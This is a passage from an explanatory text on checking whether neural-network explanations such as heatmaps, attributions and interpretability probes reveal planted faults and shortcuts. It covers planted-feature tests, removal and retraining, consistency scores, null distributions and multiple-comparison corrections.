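Training error fell by about as much as held-out error, so the original design had been underfitting slightly. Its learning curve, a plot of training and held-out error over time, would not have shown that a lower error was possible or that the filter spacing might be the problem.

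However, Zeiler and Fergus changed the size and spacing together, so their results don't show whether removing the aliasing caused the gain. With the new spacing, the network also applies its first filters at about four times as many positions, which takes more computation. Widening three middle layers, a change that needs no visualisation, lowered the held-out error by another 0.9 points. The original network matched the best published design, so it would have met the accuracy requirement for this inspection anyway.

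They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, so they scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. They call this step crucial but don't report the error rate without it.

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, doubt that anyone has since had significant success in using such insights to design better networks. They also describe a false alarm, in which they suspected a bug because the weights in the last convolutional layer of several ImageNet classifiers formed very uniform horizontal stripes. When they trained a network on photographs rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern came from the data. It also depended on the architecture. When they removed the step that averages each feature over the whole image, the stripes disappeared from two of three well-known networks. They hypothesise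 that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy.

New training runs were needed to establish that nothing was broken. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation, because the people who judge the pictures typically developed the method themselves.

### Planted faults

A fairer test is to plant a known fault and see whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using four kinds of fault and 15 attribution methods. For the first two faults, they used a small network that distinguishes birds from dogs and normally has a test accuracy of 94%.

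| Planted fault | Heatmaps | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird in front of sky, every dog in front of bamboo | Highlight the background | 97% correct on test images with the same backgrounds |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Look much the same as with correct labels | Test accuracy falls to 88% |
| Weights randomised from the top layer down | Change with some methods, but not with guided backpropagation and its relatives | Accuracy collapses |
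| Images of a kind the network never trained on | Can look like those of a suitable network | Wrong |

Reliance on the background was the only fault that the heatmaps revealed fairly consistently, and the only one that ordinary test accuracy would miss. The network had learned the backgrounds, since it correctly classified 97% of pictures that contained no animal. The maps had an SSIM of 0.78 to 0.98 with the expected result, but this standard was lenient because the expected result was each method's own map of the empty background. Compared with a plain mask of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

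For the flipped labels, the researchers compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the right label for that image and one with the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99. Some similarity is expected with only two classes, because evidence for "bird" is also evidence against "dog", and a map of absolute values doesn't distinguish between the two.

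Another kind of tool did better in a small trial, which ranked the training images by self-influence, a measure of how much an image affects the network's prediction for that same image. An engineer working down the list would check 11% of the training set, on average, before reaching a given mislabelled image, compared with about half in random order.

In a test with unfamiliar images, a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing. Its gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, but their rank correlation was practically zero. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that they ranked the importance of the pixels very differently.

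### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale.

Participants firmly rejected a network trained on randomised labels, giving it an average rating of 1.31 when they saw SmoothGrad maps and 1.94 when they saw integrated gradients. But they mostly cited its wrong predictions as their reason, not the heatmaps. The same happened with a network whose last layer was random and with a normal network that faced unfamiliar breeds. So the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have recognised from the heatmaps alone that a network had learned nothing.

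Another network had learned to associate each breed with a particular background. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so this was hard to detect from its predictions.

| Heatmaps shown | Average rating, normal network | Average rating, background network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, ratings fell by more than 1.5 points for the defective network, although some participants still recommended it. The researchers' conclusion that people fail to identify defective models from attributions is therefore a little too strong for those methods. With integrated gradients, participants rated the defective network slightly higher than the normal one. The photographs, which showed beagles in canyons and pugs on highways, may also have aroused suspicion by themselves, and the study had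 no comparison group without heatmaps. The researchers add that people might rely on predictions less in a task where they can't judge the answers themselves.

### Shortcuts nobody expects

In these tests the researchers knew where the fault was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case of an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. A network counted as faulty if adding the same feature to images from other classes changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

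A highlighted tag was poor evidence that a network relied on it. On hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty network's gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.65 with a mask that marks only the tag. The normal network's maps scored 0.56, although it ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal network's maps scored 0.76 and the faulty one's 0.71. This is probably because tags have sharp edges, which convolutional networks respond to whether or not they rely on the tag. Even someone who knew about the blurred background would find it hard to detect with any of the attribution methods.

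An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the gradient maps of the faulty and normal networks for hand X-rays had an SSIM of only 0.37. But two networks trained in the same way also give different maps, so this difference wouldn't lead the engineer to look for a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may still detect unknown shortcuts. But its approach compares explanations from faulty and clean networks, and an engineer debugging a single network usually has no clean one.

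The 2022 study also had 200 people rate dog-breed classifiers. Without any explanation, their median rating of the faulty network was 4 out of 5. SmoothGrad, a list of influential training images and TCAV each lowered the median to 3, so people became more doubtful but did not reject the network. TCAV measures whether a class score rises when the activations move towards a concept that the user has defined with examples, so someone has to think of a signal before TCAV can test for it. Among people who had been warned about possible signals, only those using TCAV rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

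Newer methods use statistics instead of relying on a person to notice a strange picture. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much of a prediction comes from an image and how much from the accompanying text, then flags cases that are unusual compared with a reference population. It flagged every case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A looser threshold flagged 81.0% of the text cases, but also 4.4% of normal cases on one dataset and 6.7% on the other.

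*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ranks the concepts inside a trained network by how suspicious they are, without needing labels for the shortcut. The method found the known shortcut on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds correlate with the type of bird. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the concepts only partly matched the known shortcut, gender. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. This is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because acting on the diagnosis improved the network.

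Planted shortcuts may be easier to find than real ones. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) objects that earlier tests on text used only extreme cases. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the share of images with a shortcut from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. As networks relied more on the shortcut, the method's scores for real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Such a fall could warn an engineer that a network isn't using the real content, but it doesn't identify the shortcut.

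Some shortcuts can't appear in the heatmap of a failed prediction. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained on images with a planted red patch mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because it wasn't in the picture, but tracing the prediction back to the most influential training image led to a sheep with the patch.

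### What a learning curve shows sooner

A learning curve takes almost no extra computation, since the training program computes the loss anyway. A classifier with ten equally common classes should start with a loss of about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the loss from giving each class equal probability. If the loss stays there, the network is not learning, and an engineer can see this long before the filters would have had time to become smooth. A loss that is still falling when training stops suggests that training was too short. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the network is overfitting.

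When the training curve doesn't reveal the cause, a quick experiment often helps more than a heatmap. An engineer can switch off regularisation and train on 20 examples, which a working network should be able to memorise. If the network can't, the code or the settings are probably wrong. The experiment won't detect a bug that scrambles the inputs, because a network can memorise scrambled inputs too. However, such a bug will keep held-out accuracy at chance.

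Software engineers have built fault-finding tools that use such measurements. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) plants faults in transformers and diagnoses them from measurements of each component taken while the program runs. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) tests such tools on planted and real faults, including wrong activation functions.

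Undertraining, overfitting and randomised weights usually show up first in the learning curves and predictions, and noisy or dead filters can help to explain the problem. Flipped labels also lower accuracy, but finding them requires searching the training data. Visualisation is more useful when the curves look normal, as with the coarse spacing in the 2012 design or a visible shortcut that the training and test images share.

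## Checks that go beyond accuracy

A heatmap can reveal a shortcut only if the explanation method highlights the features that the network uses. This is hard to check on ordinary data because nobody knows for certain which features those are. So researchers have devised tests in which they know part of the correct explanation in advance, or can compare an explanation with what chance would produce.

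### Planted features

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a heatmap would show that a cancer detector relies on a watermark. Adding a watermark to every cancer image isn't enough, because the network could still use the medical content and ignore the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by changing the labels first. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer". On average, a network that ignores the watermark can get at most this share of held-out images right:

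$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the medical content is unrelated to the new labels and $p^*$ is 50%. A network that gets 95% right must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the images predicts the labels. On 200 test images, a network that ignores the watermark has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% by luck, and practically no chance of reaching 95%.

To pass, a method should place nearly all of its attribution on the planted feature. The target area has to include every place where the feature could appear, because a network can also use its absence. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the network can predict the second class from the empty top edge.

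Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart after randomly relabelling the images. Each network's images had one of five planted features, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in colour. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, but none of the five attribution methods consistently found the features. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution on areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that an even spread would have placed there.

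As a network's accuracy rises during training, its reliance on the planted feature must rise too. Only SHAP consistently reflected this increase in its heatmaps, and only for watermarks. For other combinations of explanation method and planted feature, the trend was weak or noisy, so a more accurate network did not reliably get a better heatmap.

Researchers have also tested attention weights, the numbers some language networks use to weight each word. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so only these words revealed the label. The network labelled over 97% of reviews correctly, but these words received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. One reason may be that the network applies attention after a layer that mixes information between neighbouring words, so a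 word next to "the" can carry the same clue.

Relabelling also corrects a weakness in earlier tests. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) reported that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features, but Zhou and colleagues object that the networks could use different features from the ones the test assumed. They raise the same objection to a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who placed birds and dogs on matching backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could do well using only the animals or only the backgrounds, so a map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

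A planted-feature test requires at least one training run for each type of feature. Zhou and colleagues recommend it as a dry run before explaining the real network. But a method that finds watermarks may still miss a blur, and the test does not measure whether the real network is well trained.

### Removal and retraining

Removal tests use the original labels. If an explanation ranks the most informative pixels highest, removing those pixels should make the task harder. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. A good ranking should lower held-out accuracy more than a random ranking does.

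The retraining is necessary because networks do badly on unfamiliar images. When Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, a network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. So of the 76 points lost without retraining, about 63 were due to the unfamiliar images and only 13 to lost information.

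A small simulation shows how badly a test without retraining can mislead. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is a disturbance and $\epsilon$ is noise. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so the other 12 features contain no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked those 12 first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed them, because the model had used them to cancel the disturbance, as in the heartbeat example. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

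On three sets of photographs, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and usually worse. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps, didn't help. Two of its variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. These two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, whose neighbours often contain the same information.

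A faithful ranking can fail this test. Suppose a network uses only the first of two identical temperature columns, and the explanation correctly ranks that column first. When that column is removed, the retrained network uses the second and is just as accurate. Zhou and colleagues make this objection, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one they explained. The test measures whether a ranking finds information in the data, which matters more to a scientist than to an auditor. Even for that purpose, it can score a ranking too low, because the retrained network may still recognize a blanked-out bird by its outline.

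The full experiment covered 18 versions of the methods and 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. That makes 2,700 training runs.

### Consistency across inputs

Another check needs no altered data. Geneticists train networks to predict, for example, whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. They then search the attributions for motifs, short patterns of letters that recur in many places. A real motif should receive high attributions wherever it matters, while noise should fall on different letters each time. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) defines two scores based on this difference.

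The first score takes the tenth of positions with the highest attributions in each sequence and counts the six-letter strings around them. It then compares the frequency $p_s$ of each string $s$ there with its frequency $q_s$ in the sequences as a whole:

$$\sum_s p_s \log\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

The first score is a sum that is near zero if the high attributions fall at random and rises if they concentrate on a few strings. The second score averages the attributions over three neighbouring letters and measures how tightly the results cluster. Neither score has a fixed pass mark. Researchers first keep the networks with good test performance, then choose among them by how consistent their attributions are.

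Majdandzic and colleagues trained 390 networks on artificial sequences in which they had planted motifs. In 327 of the networks, a positive sequence had at least a 97% chance of scoring higher than a negative one. For each of these 327, they divided the average attribution on the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. Two types of network with the same average test performance, 0.976, had ratios of 0.83 and 2.79. In the first type, the ten highest attributions outside the motifs were larger on average than the attributions on them.

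Across the published averages for 26 types of network, this ratio has a correlation of only 0.24 with test performance, partly because all the networks performed almost equally well. Its correlation is 0.38 with the string score and 0.83 with the clustering score, but much of the clustering score's correlation comes from a difference between two activation functions in the first layer. Among the 13 types that use a ReLU there, the correlation is 0.11 for the clustering score and 0.82 for the string score, so neither score is dependable alone. *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* also found, on synthetic DNA, that good generalisation does not guarantee good saliency maps.

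Of 26 networks tested on measurements from human cells, the most accurate had a clustering score of 0.257, while the most consistent scored 0.613 but was clearly less accurate. Nobody knows all the true motifs in such data, so Majdandzic and colleagues could only compare the maps by eye.

The consistency check takes little compute once the candidate networks are trained, since it needs only their attributions. However, it favours a network that has learned a few motifs well over one that has learned many, and it penalises motifs whose effect depends on the surrounding sequence. A shortcut that appears in every sequence would also look highly consistent.

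### Comparing scores with chance

None of these scores alone shows how high it would be if the inputs and labels were unrelated. Researchers can estimate this by shuffling the labels, retraining the network with the same settings and recalculating the score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect in that case, called a null distribution.

Suppose a network predicts a disease from the activity of genes, and a researcher has chosen one gene in advance to test. After 99 shuffles, two of the retrained networks give that gene a SHAP score at least as high as the real one. With $B$ shuffled runs, the p-value is

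$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

which here is $(1+2)/(99+1) = 3/100$. The added 1 counts the real run. If the genes are unrelated to the disease, the real labels are just one more arbitrary arrangement, and the real score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It would come in the top three only 3% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 19 runs can reach 0.05 and 99 can reach 0.01.

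The shuffling should break only the link under test. For instance, if a brain recording yields many overlapping windows, all windows from one trial must keep the same label. *What Would Falsify It? (2026)* similarly requires claims about language models to be tested with a comparison that removes the identity of the variable in question but matches the rest of the structure as closely as possible.

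Testing many features requires a correction for multiple comparisons. In the regression on pure noise, testing all 40 coefficients at the 5% level would produce two false positives on average, and a researcher who picks the largest coefficient is likely to pick one of them. The largest was around 0.8. Tested alone, it would typically have a p-value of a few per cent and might look like a discovery.

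The problem is far worse for heatmaps. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so about 2,500 will pass at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. The threshold for this image would be about one in a million, and reaching it would take over a million retrained networks.

A better option is to record the highest score in the map for each shuffled run, and compare each pixel's score in the real map with those maxima. This also limits the chance of any false positive, and 99 runs are enough. In the regression, the largest coefficient after shuffling would also be around 0.8, so the apparent discovery would no longer be significant. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results.

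### The dead salmon

Brain scans can show false responses when researchers run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures a signal related to blood flow in each. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 responded significantly to the photographs at a threshold of 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. That many tests would produce about eight false positives on average. After correction for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

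All the major software packages already offered correction for multiple comparisons. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* had used it, but only 21% of the researchers at one conference poster session had done so.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model, on 300 film reviews and found many "significant" correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these. A harder problem is a result that is much better than guessing but no better than the same method gets on a random network.

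One study compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes that classified reviews as positive or negative did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since a probe can pick up words like "awful" even after random layers. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only at the middle layers.

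The third test checked whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude using the trained embeddings alone, and 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The probe did better with trained layers than with random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

Each null distribution tests for something different. Shuffled labels show what memorisation can produce, random weights show what the architecture and input can produce, and keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the later layers add.

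An obvious objection is the computing time required. The network that took Zeiler and Fergus 12 days to train would need over three years for 99 shuffled runs on the same graphics card. Méloux and colleagues reply that checking explanations of a finished network often requires no retraining, because researchers can shuffle only the probe's labels or randomise one part of the network. This takes much less computing time but tests less. Shuffling a probe's labels, much like a control task, does not show whether the network itself has memorised its training data.

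Méloux and colleagues also address the objection that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They reply that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses for later testing.

### Testing what an explanation predicts

An explanation can beat chance and still be wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient (2026)* shows this with sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 meaningless latents they had constructed failed this test.

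A stricter test of a label is to remove the latent's contribution from the model. If the label is right, the model should get worse mainly at predicting the token it names. Among the most strongly labelled latents, 45% passed this test, compared with 0.5% of equally active comparison latents. The labels therefore contained real information, but more than half failed. Some of those may still be correct, since another part of the model can compensate for a removed latent.

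Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of such compensation. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The explanations "the output comes from A alone" and "the output comes from B alone" both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, so both would easily beat a random network. A researcher can test the first explanation by forcing A to 0. If it were correct, the output would always be 0, but the output still follows the input through B. Forcing B to 0 refutes the second in the same way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable (2026)* cites a real case in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network.

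Sometimes it is simpler to test the network's behaviour directly and skip the attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. With a single feature, the score has to equal

$$f(x) - f(x')$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. This depends on the function's values at only two points, so it can't show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for reasonably flexible models, including most neural networks, someone using such scores to answer questions of this kind can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

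The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may behave better, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest answering a question about a feature directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. Each question needs its own set of trials, and someone has to think of the question first.

### Which faults each check detects

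| Check | Underfitting | Overfitting | Retraining noise | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with a strong known method | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Planted features | No | No | Only with several training runs | Yes, for similar features |
| Removal and retraining | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Partly, because redundant features can hide a good ranking |
| Consistency across inputs | No | Often | No | No |
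| Comparison with shuffled labels | Sometimes | Yes, if severe | Partly | Only if the method ignores what the network learned |

"Sometimes" means that the fault can cause a bad result, but a bad result doesn't identify the fault. For example, an underfitted network may have scores no higher than those of networks trained on shuffled labels, but so may a good network when the data contain no pattern. The most direct check for retraining noise is to retrain on the real labels and compare or average the explanations. Randomising the weights is a quick first test for an unfaithful method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is faithful.

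All of these checks would miss some shortcuts. For example, the letters on the COVID-19 radiographs predicted the diagnosis on held-out images, and a faithful map would highlight them consistently and pass any comparison with shuffled labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the world, because the network may compute its answers differently from the process that produced the data. Testing that hypothesis requires evidence from outside the network, such as new datasets, measurements or experiments.
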